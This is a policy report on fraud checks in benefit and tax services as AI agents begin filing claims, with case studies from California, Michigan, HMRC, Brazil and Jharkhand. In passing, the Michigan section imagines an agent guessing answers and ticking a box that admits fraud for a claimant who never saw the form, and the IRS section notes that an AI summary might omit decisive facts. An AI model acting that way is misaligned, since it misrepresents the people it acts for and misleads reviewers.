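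DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*, an update for instructors, reports that the agency suspended online booking for 1,178 driving licence numbers and closed off seven business accounts that had kept trying to book. Suspended learners can still book by phone, so a mistaken suspension shouldn't prevent anyone from taking a test. These numbers measure enforcement and don't show whether learners now wait less or whether most resellers have gone. If waiting times fall, part of the reason will be that examiners carried out almost two million tests in the year to March 2026, 8.6% more than the year before.

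DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) acknowledges that the new rules added no extra identity checks. A reseller who has a learner's details may therefore still be able to sign in as the learner. DVSA can look for unusual activity, but a reseller with 500 customers can spread that activity across 500 genuine licence numbers.

DVSA's terms forbid bots and automated searching, which rules out an honest learner's AI agent as well as a reseller's software. The ban is defensible where slots are scarce and go to whoever is fastest. DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* says that most learners in its consultation wanted full control of their booking, but that some professionals disagree. DVSA could instead collect requests for a day and draw the winners at random. A fast agent would then have no advantage, and DVSA would only need to make sure that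 each learner entered once.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA puzzles were already unreliable in 2024, when Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer published the study that Schmitz and colleagues cite, and agents have since become much better at reading and clicking on web pages. An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA can also ask its user to solve it, then continue. The CAPTCHA then correctly detects a person, but that person may not have read anything else on the page.

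Indian Railways had CAPTCHAs by 2023 and still found that bots accounted for up to half of its early logins in 2025. There might have been even more bots without them, since CAPTCHAs probably still stop some simple programs. But a public body shouldn't treat a solved CAPTCHA as evidence that a person is present, and people with poor eyesight may now find CAPTCHAs harder than agents do.

A CAPTCHA is the wrong check for a service that accepts agents, because solving a puzzle doesn't help a benefit office establish whether the claimant authorised the request.

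### Fees

A fee makes each extra request cost money, even if an agent makes it easy to write. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of requests written by AI. Schmitz and colleagues say such responses appear effective, but the Australian example can't support that yet because, by their own account, the government has only considered the fees.

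In the simple model of applying, where the agent costs $2, a $60 claim is worth making if its chance of success is at least one in thirty. Adding a $10 fee raises that threshold to one in five. The fee would stop many speculative claims but would hardly deter a thief, because a false $4,000 claim with a one in ten chance of success is worth $400 on average, far more than the fee.

The office could return the $10 fee when a claim succeeds. Someone with a 90% chance of success would then lose $1 on average, and someone with a 5% chance would lose $9.50. This is fairer, but it doesn't help a person who doesn't have $10. Exempting people on low incomes would help, but staff would have to check who qualified, which would add to the workload the fee was meant to reduce.

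Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications. A fee is easier to justify for bulk requests from companies, such as a data firm that wants 50,000 records, than for a tenant's claim or a journalist's question to a ministry. The public body could give everyone some free requests each year and charge for any more, but it would need reliable identity checks to stop people from getting extra free requests under several names.

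### Blocking network addresses

During a public consultation on the national energy plan, Japan's authorities blocked submissions from certain network addresses. Such a block takes only minutes to set up and can stop a single computer that is sending thousands of comments. But everyone in an office or a student hall may share one address, so a block aimed at one campaigner could also stop 200 other people from commenting.

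Agents make it even harder to limit use by IP address. When an agent runs in its operator's data centre, the public body may see the data centre's address instead of the user's. Blocking that address because of one customer could cut off thousands. A determined attacker can also switch addresses, as did the thief who used 9,000 of them to take Estonia's identity photos.

Indian Railways blocks foreign IP addresses when its most popular ticket sales open. This could shut out a passenger in Delhi whose agent runs on a server in Singapore, while a tout with a computer in Delhi gets through. Address blocks are reasonable for a few hours during an attack, if staff review them and there is another way to apply. Permanent blocks mostly separate people by how they connect to the internet.

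### Long submissions and slow fraud

A rate limit counts a one-page letter and a 4,000-page letter as one request each. Suppose an office used to get 1,000 objection letters a month, and each took ten minutes to read, for a total of 167 hours. If agents make the letters longer, so that each takes 40 minutes, 900 letters will take 600 hours. The office would then need more than three times as many staff to read a tenth fewer letters. Schmitz and colleagues therefore don't expect rate limits to help much with longer submissions, which made up most of the cases they found.

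An office could require one token per page or limit the length of each objection. But an agent could divide a long objection into several short ones, and someone with a complicated case may need the space. The law may also require the office to read everything it receives. A form with separate fields for the disputed figure, the reason and the evidence would usually save more time, because staff could find the main point without reading the rest.

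Rate limits also do little against a patient fraudster. Suppose an office normally gets 1,000 claims a day and pauses the service for review at 1,500. The thief with 5,000 stolen identities can file 200 claims a day and finish in 25 days, without pushing the daily total much above 1,200. If he spreads them over 50 operators, each sends only four of his claims a day. He stays under the limits for each person, each operator and the whole service, and with 1,667 bank accounts he also stays under the limit for each account.

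The limits still make the fraudster take 25 days to file 5,000 claims, instead of one morning. If a victim complains on the fifth day, the fraudster has filed only 1,000. But the delay helps only if the office can work out which other claims are his and hasn't already paid them.

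## Checking claims before money is paid

A fraudster who files slowly enough to stay under every rate limit still gets nothing if the office spots that his claims are fraudulent before it pays them. But the checks can't take long, because honest claimants need the money for rent and food.

Suppose Daniel Reyes, a cook, loses his job and has an agent file an unemployment claim worth $400 a week. The office could check it in this order:

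| Step | Question | Fraud it can catch | Fraud it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Is the claimant really Daniel? | Stolen and invented identities | Daniel hiding wages, or an intruder who takes over his account later |
| 2. Cross-matches | Do other bodies' records fit the claim? | Claims in the names of prisoners, dead people or people with jobs | Cash work, or a stolen identity whose owner really is unemployed |
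| 3. Employer confirmation | Did the job exist, and why did it end? | Impostors who claim for someone still at work | A fictitious employer, which confirms its own lies |
| 4. Bank account | Does the account belong to Daniel? | Payments redirected to a thief | An account that a thief opened in Daniel's name |
| 5. Links to other claims | Do other claims share his address, phone or account? | Batches of claims from one fraudster | A single false claim, or a batch with varied details |
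| 6. Manual review | Can a trained person explain the warning signs? | Odd combinations that no automatic rule covers | Claims that no earlier check flagged |
| 7. Payment | Has anything changed since approval? | A last-minute change of bank details | A new job that nobody has reported |

The automatic checks come early because they cost little and take seconds. The employer may need a week or more to reply, so the office should send its request to the employer as soon as the claim arrives and carry on with the other checks while it waits.

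The check for links between claims works better as more claims arrive. A single claim from an address looks ordinary, but forty from the same address look suspicious, and by then the first 39 may already have passed. The office therefore has to repeat this check on older claims, ideally before each weekly payment.

Adding checks helps most when they use different evidence. Suppose two checks each miss one false claim in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one false claim in 25 gets past both. But if both compare a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, a thief who has all three passes both, so the second check adds almost nothing. The employer's answer is useful because a thief can't control that answer just by having a stolen Social Security number.

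### How US states cross-match claims

Most US states compare claims with many kinds of records. Evermore lists records of wages, new hires, deaths, prisoners, driving licences, immigration status and workers' compensation, among others. These records overlap, but each has gaps. Wage records can show whether Daniel earned what he says, but employers report them only once a quarter. New-hire directories are more up to date and can show that he has started another job.

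When a state sends a claim to the Integrity Data Hub, the hub gives it a unique number and looks for the same details in claims from other states. If Daniel's Social Security number also appears in claims from two other states, the hub flags his claim. Route Fifty's *Data matching flags suspicious unemployment claims* (2021) explains that the state learns which other states have the same details and which cross-match raised the flag, but does not receive the other states' data. The state also gets an identity score with up to five reasons for it.

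The reasons a claim was flagged help staff more than its score does, because a reviewer can investigate "This number appears in two other states" but not a score of 62. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a recent move.

The hub also checks for suspicious email domains and foreign internet addresses. These checks will need adjusting for agents, because Daniel's claim may come from an operator's server abroad even though he is at home in Ohio.

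States confirm claimants' jobs through the State Information Data Exchange System (SIDES), which sends employers questions electronically and returns their answers in a standard format. In a 2026 survey of 34 states, 33 used it and the other planned to start that year. Most said it helped them pay faster and more accurately, but too few employers take part. When an employer doesn't answer, the state learns nothing about the claim, and it would be unfair to count the silence against the claimant.

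The value of employers' answers also depends on how well the office checks employers, because SIDES sends questions about a fictitious employer's staff to the fraudster who invented it. An office should look more closely at a new company if most of its supposed staff file claims within months of the company's first contact with the system.

#### Who owns the bank account

The Integrity Data Hub now offers bank account verification through Do Not Pay, a US Treasury service that helps agencies avoid improper payments. According to NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies, the link also brings better death data, and a state must sign an amended agreement before it can use the bank service (*Integrity Data Hub Integrates with Treasury's Do Not Pay*).

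A good account check confirms that the bank account is open and belongs to the claimant. Checking only that it is open would not stop a thief, whose account is usually open too. The office has to repeat the check whenever someone changes the account, because an intruder who takes over an existing claim will keep the claimant's name and change only the bank account.

If the name on a claim doesn't match the name on the bank account, the agency has reason to ask why before paying. The claimant may be using a spouse's account, or the bank may spell the claimant's name differently. The check also misses people who claim in their own name and then lend or sell their account to a fraudster.

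### What states catch before they pay

Many states told Evermore and Parker that they flag most suspected fraud before payment, but this doesn't count fraud that nobody suspects. If a state stops 80 false claims, later discovers that it paid 20 more, and never notices another 100, it will report that it stopped 80% of false claims when it actually stopped 40%.

The federal Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme helps with this problem by auditing a limited number of decisions in each state. Its audits also show how much overpayment has nothing to do with stolen identities. In the latest figures Evermore gives, 36% of overpayments came from claimants who had not looked for work as required or had misreported their search, and 23.8% came from misreported earnings. Some claimants simply enter wages in the week they receive them instead of the week they earned them. An agent that kept a log of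 job applications and asked what the claimant earned in each week might prevent more overpayments than another identity check.

The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* gives estimates for individual fraud checks, covering January to September 2024. The table shows its figures for unemployment insurance.

| Check | Claims | Fraud prevented, by EDD's estimate |
|---|---|---|
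| Several claims at one address | 31,115 | $153.5 million |
| EDD's own identity checks | 44,376 | $149.5 million |
| Commercial screening tool | 5,526 | $19.3 million |
| Cross-match with state prisons, state hospitals and juvenile justice | 525 | $2.4 million |

The address check, which EDD did not use until months into the pandemic, now has the largest total. But the totals are a poor guide to which check works best. A check that runs early removes claims that a later one would also have caught. EDD also describes these amounts as potential fraud, so some claimants may have been honest. The prison check has the smallest total partly because the commercial tool separately screens for people in county jails and federal prisons.

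A failed identity check is weak evidence of fraud. In one set of unemployment benefit claims, 1.15 million people started verification with ID.me, EDD's outside identity service. ID.me attributed 7,028 of these cases to fraud. Another 140,000 people gave up or did not pass, and neither ID.me nor EDD counts them as fraudsters.

California also shows that joining a shared system is only a first step. EDD joined the Integrity Data Hub in June 2023 and sends it new claims daily. More than a year later, when EDD wrote its assessment, it was still reviewing the hub's data and working out what it needed for the next phase.

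### The device data British tax software must send

A public body can also use information about the device that sent a request. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), requires software companies to collect this information for it. Almost 3,000 providers connect to its APIs, which handled over 5.4 billion requests in 2024–25, according to HMRC (2026).

Software that uses the main APIs for value added tax (VAT) and income tax must attach what HMRC calls fraud prevention headers. HMRC's *Directions under regulation 2(2) of the Delivery of Tax Information through Software* lists 16 items for a web-based product, including the device's identifier, internet address, time zone and screen size, the user's account names, and when the user last passed a second login step. HMRC uses the data to check that the right person is in the account and to find other victims once it discovers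 a fraud. It also uses the data in prosecutions, according to HMRC's *Send fraud prevention data* (2025).

Suppose a plumber in Leeds files her VAT return every quarter from the same laptop. If a return claiming a large refund arrives from a new device in another time zone, HMRC has a reason to check it before paying. The reason is stronger if the new device has also filed for 60 other businesses and doesn't belong to an accountant.

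Suppose the plumber asks an agent to file the return. The agent opens her bookkeeping software in a browser on the agent operator's server, and the software collects the data from that browser.

| Data | When the plumber files | When an agent files from a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | The same laptop each quarter | A new identifier each session, or one that many customers share |
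| Internet address | Her home or office | The operator's data centre |
| Time zone | Britain | Wherever the server is set to |
| Screen and window size | Those of her laptop | A virtual screen, perhaps the same for thousands of customers |
| Second login step | Probably the plumber | Perhaps the agent, if it can read her codes |
| Product name | The bookkeeping software | The bookkeeping software, with no mention of the agent |

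An honest agent would therefore look much like an intruder. If HMRC's systems stopped flagging returns from that data centre because most were genuine, they would also miss a thief who used the same agent. But if the agent runs on the plumber's own laptop, all the data looks normal even when she has never seen the return.

HMRC's definitions only partly resolve this. *What you need to send* defines the originating device as the one that initiates an action. That is still the user's device even if the action waits on a server before the software sends it. By that logic, an operator should send data about the phone the plumber used to give the instruction. But if she said in January "file my VAT whenever it's due", data about her phone in January is weak evidence about a return in April.

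HMRC has a separate category, batch processing, for requests that no user initiates. It requires only 11 items of data, with none about the second login step or the screen. If requests made under a standing instruction were put in this category, HMRC would get the least evidence about the person when the agent had the most freedom.

The operator can't fill the gaps with made-up values. HMRC's *Getting it right* describes automatic tests of the format and manual tests of whether values are realistic. A company that can't collect an item has to explain why. HMRC can fine a company up to £3,000 a year for each product or block it from the APIs. Blocking would matter more to a large operator, which would hardly notice the fine.

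HMRC does not let agents avoid these rules by using its website. HMRC (2026) forbids people from sharing their sign-in details and bans software that signs in and imitates a user, even just to read data. It promised clearer rules on automation later in the year. HMRC's *Development practices* also states that HMRC does not support software that clicks through the screens where a user grants access to an API. The plumber should therefore approve the connection herself.

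A public body that copies HMRC's approach should ask for separate data about the person and the agent. In the plumber's case, it would ask which device she last used to approve something and when, along with the agent's number, operator and mandate. It should also ask whether she started the request herself or the agent did so under a standing instruction. A dishonest operator could still lie, but the body could check the operator's answers against its own records of approvals.

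### Forged medical certificates

Device data does not show whether an attached document is genuine. In Brazil, people who are too ill to work can claim benefit through the Atestmed service by uploading an identity document and a medical certificate, without seeing a government doctor. The social security institute, INSS, introduced it to shorten the queue for examinations. Tribuna de Minas' *Quem precisar se afastar do trabalho poderá pedir auxílio* reports that the government has extended for another year a rule allowing up to 90 days of benefit this way.

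People could forge certificates without AI. In *Máfia da falta ao trabalho*, Proscholdt (2026) found false certificates advertised online from R$29, about $5. AI can make them even cheaper and word each one differently, so staff can't spot fakes by their identical wording. Schmitz and colleagues count such certificates among their cases of flooding.

In January 2024 INSS began using AI to check uploaded medical certificates. The program checks the doctor's name, signature and registration number, and where the file came from, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). In 2023 INSS had rejected 46% of the 1.6 million requests it received through Atestmed because they did not meet its rules. A genuine certificate can fail for lack of a date, so the 46% is not a forgery rate.

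Checks like these catch a certificate from an invented doctor, but not one that copies a real doctor's name and number. Proscholdt covers a case in the state of Espírito Santo in which a false certificate used a cardiologist's name. Every detail on such a certificate can be correct even though the doctor never wrote it. Software that looks for traces of AI in the image may help for a while, but forgers can keep trying until their file passes, and the software may reject an honest patient's blurry photo.

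It is safer to check a medical certificate with whoever issued it. The clinic could put each certificate in a register and give the patient a reference number. The benefit office would then use the number to fetch the certificate from the register and ignore any uploaded copy. A forger could still invent a number, but the register would have no certificate under it. Findes' *Plataforma do CFM ira combater emissao de atestados medicos falsos* (2024) describes Atesta CFM, a free validation platform that Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) launched in September 2024 for this kind of check.

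The same approach works for payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements, if the issuer keeps a record that the office can query. It also saves the claimant's agent from finding and uploading the document. It doesn't stop a corrupt doctor from registering a false certificate, though the office can see if one doctor has signed 900 in a month. Some clinics and landlords will have no digital records, so the office still needs to accept paper from their patients and tenants. It can telephone the issuer when a lot of money is at stake.

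### AI in fraud review

In the 2026 survey, states reported a bottleneck in manual review, which can get worse quickly. If an office can review 1,000 flagged claims a week but starts receiving 1,500, then after eight weeks 4,000 claims will be waiting, and each new one will wait four weeks.

One response is to have AI prepare the cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already uses machine learning to find anomalies in tax returns, then compares the suspicious returns with other data. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI agent for the next stage. When a taxpayer answers a letter from the IRS, the agent summarises the reply and builds a case file for an employee, who makes the decision.

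This is a sensible use of AI, because reading and filing take up much of a reviewer's time and a wrong summary does not by itself cause a refund to be refused. But a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. If a taxpayer explains on page nine that the suspicious payment came from selling a car, and the agent omits this, the reviewer will decide without the most important fact. The file should link each point to the page it came from, and reviewers should read the whole reply before deciding against someone.

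The IRS official in charge, Jim Clifford, gave no results and no date for wider use. He said the agency is "99% accurate" at stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft, but that figure describes its existing defences, not the agent. It is also unclear what the 99% measures. If it is the share of attempts that the IRS stops, it does not show how many honest refunds the IRS delays.

Other agencies' results are also hard to judge. INSS's 46% rejection rate dates from before its AI checks began. EDD's estimates for its screening tool don't show how many flagged claimants were honest. EDD was also still examining the limits of what its supplier had told it about the tool's algorithms.

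An agency could measure the effect of AI fairly cheaply. It could assign flagged cases at random to reviewers with or without an AI-prepared file, then have experienced staff decide a sample again without knowing the first decision. It should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately and record how long each case took. It should also investigate some claims that nobody flagged, since no other part of the trial would show what the AI had missed.

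Human reviewers need the same scrutiny. One government doctor in Brazil spent less than five minutes on each Atestmed request and refused more than 90% of them, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). The usual refusal rate is 35% to 40%. The ministry found the case by comparing doctors' refusal rates, and any office can do the same for its own staff.

### Holding payments and the cost of delay

While a flagged claim waits for review, the office can either keep paying it or hold the money. Suppose 50 false claims get through each week, each worth $400 a week, and the office recovers none of the money. If it detects them after eight weeks, that week's intake has cost:

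50 × $400 × 8 = $160,000

If it detects them after two weeks, the loss is $40,000. Detecting them six weeks earlier therefore saves $120,000 on every week's intake, or about $6.2 million a year.

The faster review may cost less than it seems. Suppose the office flags 200 claims a week, including the 50 false ones, and each takes an hour to review. Staff must review 200 claims a week to keep the queue from growing, whether it is two weeks long or eight. To shorten it from eight weeks to two, they only need to clear the extra six weeks of claims once. That takes 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at $50 an hour, which the office would earn back within about a week of shortening the queue.

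Holding payment during the review would prevent the remaining $40,000 loss, but it would also delay money for the 150 honest claimants among the 200. With a two-week queue, each waits for $800. If the delay costs them an average of $100 in overdraft fees and late rent, the total harm is $15,000, so the hold looks worthwhile. With an eight-week queue, each waits for $3,200, and some lose their car or home. If the average harm is then $1,500, the total is $225,000, more than the $160,000 the hold would save.

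The harm figures are invented, and a real office would struggle to measure the harm. But harm probably grows faster than the wait does, because people use up their savings first and then fall behind on rent. A hold that is reasonable when staff review claims promptly can therefore become unreasonable when reviews are delayed, even if the flags are just as accurate. Managers most want to hold every claim during a surge, which is also when the queue is longest.

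Some flags are stronger evidence of fraud than others, so the office shouldn't treat them all alike. It can hold a claim made in a dead person's name until it gets an explanation. If a claim shares an address with four others, the claimants might live in a shared house, and the office could pay the claim while it checks. Staff should first review the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, either because the payment is large or because the claimant has already waited a long time.

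The office can also hold part of a payment. If Daniel applies ten weeks late, he may be due $4,000 in backdated benefit as well as $400 for the current week. The office could pay the $400 now and hold the $4,000 until it has heard from his employer. This would give an honest claimant money for food during the review, and the office would lose $400 for each week of review on a false claim instead of $4,400 at once.

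## Protecting honest claimants from wrongful refusal

Even an accurate fraud check can flag more honest claims than false ones. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false. Its check catches 90% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 450 false claims and 475 honest ones (false positives). If only 1% of the claims are false, the same check flags 90 false claims and 495 honest ones.

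| Claims | False claims | False claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Chance that a flagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20,000 | 500 (2.5%) | 450 | 975 | 32% |

The last row shows what could happen if agents helped another 10,000 entitled people to claim. The office would flag 500 more honest claimants than in the first row, even though fraud had not increased and the check had not changed.

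Most checks give each claim a score, and the office flags claims that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a higher threshold would catch only 70% of false claims but flag only 1% of honest ones. With 5% fraud, raising the threshold would spare 380 honest claimants and let through 100 more false claims, or about four people spared for each extra false claim. With 1% fraud, it would spare 396 and let through 20, or about 20 people for each. An office that considers a missed fraud ten times as bad as a wrong flag should therefore keep the lower threshold when fraud is at 5% and raise it when fraud is at 1%. A threshold set during a fraud wave may be too low once fraud falls.

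The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the office does next. The office can accept many wrong flags if each one leads to a text message that the claimant can answer in a minute, but not if each one stops somebody's rent money.

Fraud can also be far rarer than 1%. From 14 April 2025, the US Social Security Administration held new benefit claims made by phone for three days while software checked them for fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that only two of more than 110,000 claims were highly likely to be fraudulent, and that the checks slowed retirement claims by 25%. The software may have missed some fraud, but the agency dropped the hold. The agency had also been checking the wrong step, since its own justification concerned calls to change bank details, which it linked to about 40% of direct deposit fraud (Fortune,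 2025).

State unemployment agencies have had similar trouble. Evermore told Congress that one state had recently flagged half of its new claims, and that the vast majority of those flagged proved legitimate.

### Stopping payment before asking

In December 2020, California's unemployment agency, EDD, hired a fraud consultant to review nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped paying all of them without warning. Claimants then had to verify themselves through a new identity service or lose their accounts. More than 600,000 proved their identity, but only after weeks of missed payments, according to *LAO Report Overview* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on spending.

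The nearly 500,000 remaining claims probably included most of those filed by thieves, who would have struggled to pass the identity check, but a claimant's silence does not prove fraud. The office's full report, *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), gives two innocent reasons why people ignored EDD's identity requests during the pandemic. Many had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to send in their documents. At least 55% of the claims the consultant flagged therefore came from real claimants, and the true share was probably higher. The identity check provided little evidence about whether any of the 600,000 who passed it had hidden wages.

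Counting claims as fraudulent because the claimant didn't respond can greatly inflate an estimate of fraud. California's Employment Development Department did this when it estimated that pandemic fraud in the state's regular unemployment programme came to $1.3 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the real figure may have been as low as $100 million.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, made a similar mistake in 2025. To find people who had moved abroad but still received child benefit, it checked claimants against Home Office travel data. Between August and October it opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending each person's payments at once and asking for evidence that they lived in Britain.

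A pilot the year before had gone better. Staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped anyone who still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC then replaced its experienced staff with temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent people a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

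By July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 (61%) of the 23,700 people whose cases it had closed were eligible, its chief executive told a parliamentary committee (Marks, 2026). Some of them may have been ineligible, because HMRC had started to accept people's word over the phone. The 14,400 were only about one in 480 of the families on child benefit, but they outnumbered the ineligible people HMRC found. The travel data was still useful, since HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. HMRC could have sent the same letters while it kept paying.

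HMRC now gives people a month to reply before suspending payment, and has put the payroll check back at the start. Almost half of the first 650 people whose cases it closed under the new process were ineligible. That figure could change a lot. In the first round, the ineligible share rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because HMRC confirmed most of the eligible people first.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

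From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed fraud. The system looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, but some of those differences came from its own arithmetic.

Suppose a cook earns $5,200 in January and then loses her job. Her employer reports her wages once a quarter, so MiDAS would spread the $5,200 over 13 weeks, or $400 a week. If she truthfully reported no wages for February, she would seem to be hiding $400 a week.

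MiDAS then put a questionnaire in her online account. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* recounts the rest of the process as claimants described it in their lawsuit. Claimants had ten days to reply, but many no longer checked their accounts because the system searched six years of old claims. It treated a missed deadline, or certain answers to the multiple-choice questions, as proof of deliberate fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so someone who had supposedly received $3,000 too much owed $15,000 in all.

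The agency later reviewed all the cases from this period in which claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone. An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

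A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said most of these claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often detected real mismatches but wrongly attributed them to fraud, with no means of determining why they had occurred. An AI agent that guesses answers could create more such mismatches. It could also tick the wrong box on a questionnaire like Michigan's and in effect admit fraud on behalf of a claimant who has never seen the form.

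The agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings that the computer had started and then passed to a human investigator. These may have been different kinds of case, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the value of human review. But a 44% error rate suggests that many investigators were confirming what the computer had already decided.

The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Some had their wages or tax refunds seized, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt. A $20 million settlement covered only about 3,000 of them, because it was limited to people who had been made to pay without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023). The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended (Michigan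 Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

Despite making all these accusations, the agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based only on mismatches a computer found.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

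The best evidence on how identity checks affect honest claimants comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, where the government began to require an Aadhaar fingerprint check before people could collect subsidised grain. The check started earlier in 87 of 132 areas, chosen at random. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) compares households there with those in areas still using the old system.

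In early 2017, about 20% of the grain in the areas without the fingerprint check never reached the households it was meant for. The check did not reduce this leakage, but it made it harder for some entitled people to get their food. Widows, elderly people and manual workers had the most trouble. The Wire describes an 88-year-old farmer, Bonjh Hembrom, whose fingerprints failed several times at the ration shop.

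The fingerprint check failed to save grain because it targeted fake ration cards, which were at most 3% of all cards. Much of the loss came from shopkeepers who gave real customers less than their full ration, which they could do just as easily after checking a fingerprint.

In July 2017 the state added a second reform called reconciliation. If the electronic records showed that a shopkeeper should still have grain in stock, the state sent him less the next month. Many shopkeepers had already disposed of the grain, so their customers went without. In the areas that had started the check early, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing in the first month. Over four months, for every 100 kg the state held back, households lost 49 kg and leakage fell by 51 kg.

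Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Drèze et al., whose earlier survey had found "pain without gain", object that this conclusion makes the reforms sound more successful than they were. The fall in corruption came from reconciliation, which the state introduced everywhere at once, so the randomised comparison did not measure it. Most of the reduction had disappeared within three months, and the state then suspended reconciliation.

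The critics are right about the fingerprint check. According to the experimental evidence, it did harm without reducing theft. It is still unclear whether reconciliation could work with better preparation. An office considering a stricter identity check should first find out how much of its loss comes from impostors.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar, calling the cards fake. Most of the cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others. Nobody had told them why their cards no longer worked. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of an 11-year-old girl who died after prolonged hunger that September.

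### Who gets caught by rules aimed at agents

Rules meant to keep out suspicious software will often catch the people who most need help. A blind claimant may use an agent because the form doesn't work with her screen reader, and a man with a tremor may use one because he can't type. If the office treats very fast typing or a data centre's internet address as a sign of fraud, it will flag both of them but not a confident claimant who types his own answers.

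Poverty has similar effects, because checks for linked claims catch people who share a phone or a bank account. Poorer people are also more likely to move in with family when they lose a job, and so to share an address. Evermore describes a state with many Puerto Rican residents where the system flagged addresses in Puerto Rico as dangerous foreign ones.

An average error rate can hide all this. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 honest claimants in the first example depend on an agent or a helper. If the check flags 115 of these 500 (23%) and 360 of the other 9,000 (4%), the total is still 475 and the average is still 5%.

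The same people may also find it harder to show that their claims are honest. If 90% of the 360 answer the office's letter in time but only 60% of the 115 do, 36 people in the group of 9,000 would lose their benefit, compared with 46 in the group of 500.

Removing one way to use a service can have much the same effect as a mistaken fraud flag. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration proposed that people who phoned to claim benefits or change their bank details should have to verify their identity online or at an office. It dropped the plan after protests on behalf of older and disabled people, according to AARP, which represents older Americans. Anyone who couldn't travel and didn't use the internet would have needed help to comply.

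Missed payments also do more damage to people without savings. In *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough*, Hickey (2026) points out that one error can mean an empty fridge or missed medication. Hickey was writing about wrongly suspended benefits in New Zealand, where some of those affected had done everything the ministry required.

### The case for strict checks

Weak checks also hurt honest people. If a thief claims benefits in Ruth Cole's name, she may discover it only when she applies herself and the office says it is already paying her. She then has to prove her identity to an office that has the thief's phone number and address on file. The office may even try to recover from her the money it paid the thief. Evermore notes that criminal groups use the same stolen identities against banks and other programmes, so she may have to deal with fraud there too.

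Suppose 300 of the 450 false claims in the first example use stolen identities. If the office dropped its check to spare 475 honest claimants, it would expose 300 other people to false claims in their names. Most of the 475 might clear up the problem with a ten-minute call, while a victim of identity theft can spend months on it. On those numbers, the office should keep the check.

But a strict check doesn't have to stop payments or accuse anyone of fraud. EDD could have asked the same 1.1 million people to prove their identity without first stopping their money, and Michigan could have investigated the same mismatches without calling them fraud. Cases are harder when waiting even a few days to stop a payment would let a thief take a large sum. The office may then have to hold the payment first, but it can still tell the claimant the same day and review the case quickly.

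### Notice, review and appeal

An office should normally give notice before it suspends a payment. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have given people 30 days to prove their identity, which is about what HMRC now allows. The notice should name the record that caused the problem and say what evidence would resolve it. For example, a claimant can answer "The travel data shows that you left on 3 May but not that you came back", but cannot answer "We have concerns about your claim."

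The notice should go to the claimant as well as the agent, because the agent might guess the answer or belong to a company that has closed. If someone has just changed the bank account on a claim, the office can keep paying into the old one while it checks. This protects a claimant if a thief has taken over their online account, but the office needs another way to pay people whose old bank account has closed.

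Anyone who fails an identity check needs another way to prove who they are. Evermore recommends several, including an in-person visit, paper documents, a secure upload and a video call with staff. She adds that some claimants don't know these options exist, or even that their claim is on hold. The office should let a relative or adviser help, but each option has to provide equally good evidence of identity, because thieves will look for the easiest one.

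Deadlines should apply to the office as well as the claimant. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because it had not received or processed identity documents in time, while an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail sat in each of its field offices. An office could promise to review documents within, say, 14 days and start provisional payments if it misses that deadline. The office should not record a claimant's missed deadline as fraud. It can close the claim as unverified and reopen it when the documents arrive.

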